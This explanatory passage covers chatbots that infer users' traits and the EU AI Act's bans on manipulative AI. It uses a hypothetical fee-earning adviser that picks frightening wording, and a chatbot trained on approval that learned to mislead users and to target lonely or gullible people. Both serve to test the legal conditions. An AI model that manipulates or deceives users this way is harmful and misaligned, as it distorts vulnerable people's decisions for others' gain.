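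Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the system. After six turns, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Participants wanted to see and control the guesses, but five were uncomfortable with the chatbot making them, and seven worried about privacy. Correct guesses made people trust the chatbot more, and signs of stereotyping made them trust it less.

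The extra trust could be a problem because a manipulative adviser might also guess the woman's age correctly, so she can't judge from a correct guess whether its advice is honest. The dashboard can display only traits that somebody has trained a probe for, and a company that exploits gullible users is unlikely to train one for gullibility. It also can't show when the system chose a message because that message persuades people in general.

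*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that users can read and delete the memories some commercial chatbots store about them, but distinguishes these memories from inferences, which go beyond what a user stated. This distinction is not always clear, because chatbots can also save memories without being asked (*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026). That study used copies of personal data that people had requested under European privacy law and donated to researchers, so outsiders can, without a company's help, audit some of what it stores.

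In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), users had particular trouble managing information that the system had inferred about them. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes an interface, Latent Mirror, that would show an inference alongside its source. For example, it might show that the system has inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once. The user could then correct the inference.

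### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the first ban, which covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if such a technique materially distorts how a person or group behaves, or is meant to do so.

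*The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the ban applies only if every condition is met. Even if a regulator suspected the fee-earning mole adviser, which always chooses its alarming wording, the adviser would be banned only if it met them all.

| What the regulator has to prove | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone put the system on the market, put it into service or used it | The app is on sale |
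| It used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Company records showing that it chose words to frighten users |
| The technique aimed to distort behaviour materially, or had that effect | A trial in which 89% of users see a doctor after the alarming wording and 61% after the plain one |
| It appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and led them to one they would not otherwise have made | Users who put their risk at 52% when the adviser's own estimate was 31% |
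| It was reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Unnecessary surgery or heavy debt, but probably not a lost morning |

The trial would show that the wording changed some users' decisions, but not which users were affected. Of every 89 users who went to the doctor, about 61 would have gone anyway. To say what a particular user would have done otherwise, the regulator would need its own human cognitive model.

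Intent could be just as difficult to prove. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines describe techniques as purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence or control behaviour, or objectively aim to do so. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. If a chatbot learned to mislead people because doing so won their approval, its developer could argue that nobody designed it to manipulate, and the regulator could argue that its behaviour objectively aimed to gain approval by misleading people.

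The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. *Boundaries Of AI* (Carette, 2026) gives examples from the guidelines, including a game that uses personalised rewards to get children addicted and a system that targets older people with deceptive offers. The ban might not protect lonely or gullible adults, although the chatbot trained on approval learned to pick out users like these. Akbulut and colleagues point out that this ban also applies only when significant harm has occurred or is likely.

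Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory, and the guidelines, published two days later, are not binding. IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that the AI Office and national authorities formally gained the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce the bans. National authorities would handle most ordinary applications, such as the mole adviser, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

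Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help regulators obtain company records. Neither Verdict nor IBTimes UK mentions any case under the manipulation ban. Regulators and courts may interpret the ban's conditions differently from the guidelines.

The requirement of significant harm excludes ordinary advertising and helpful nudges from the ban, but it could also exempt small harms to very many people. If the mole adviser sent a million users its alarming wording instead of its plain one, about 280,000 more of them would see a doctor, and each might lose only a morning. A regulator could argue that the harm to the whole group was significant, since the ban covers groups as well as individuals, but the company would reply that no single user had suffered much.
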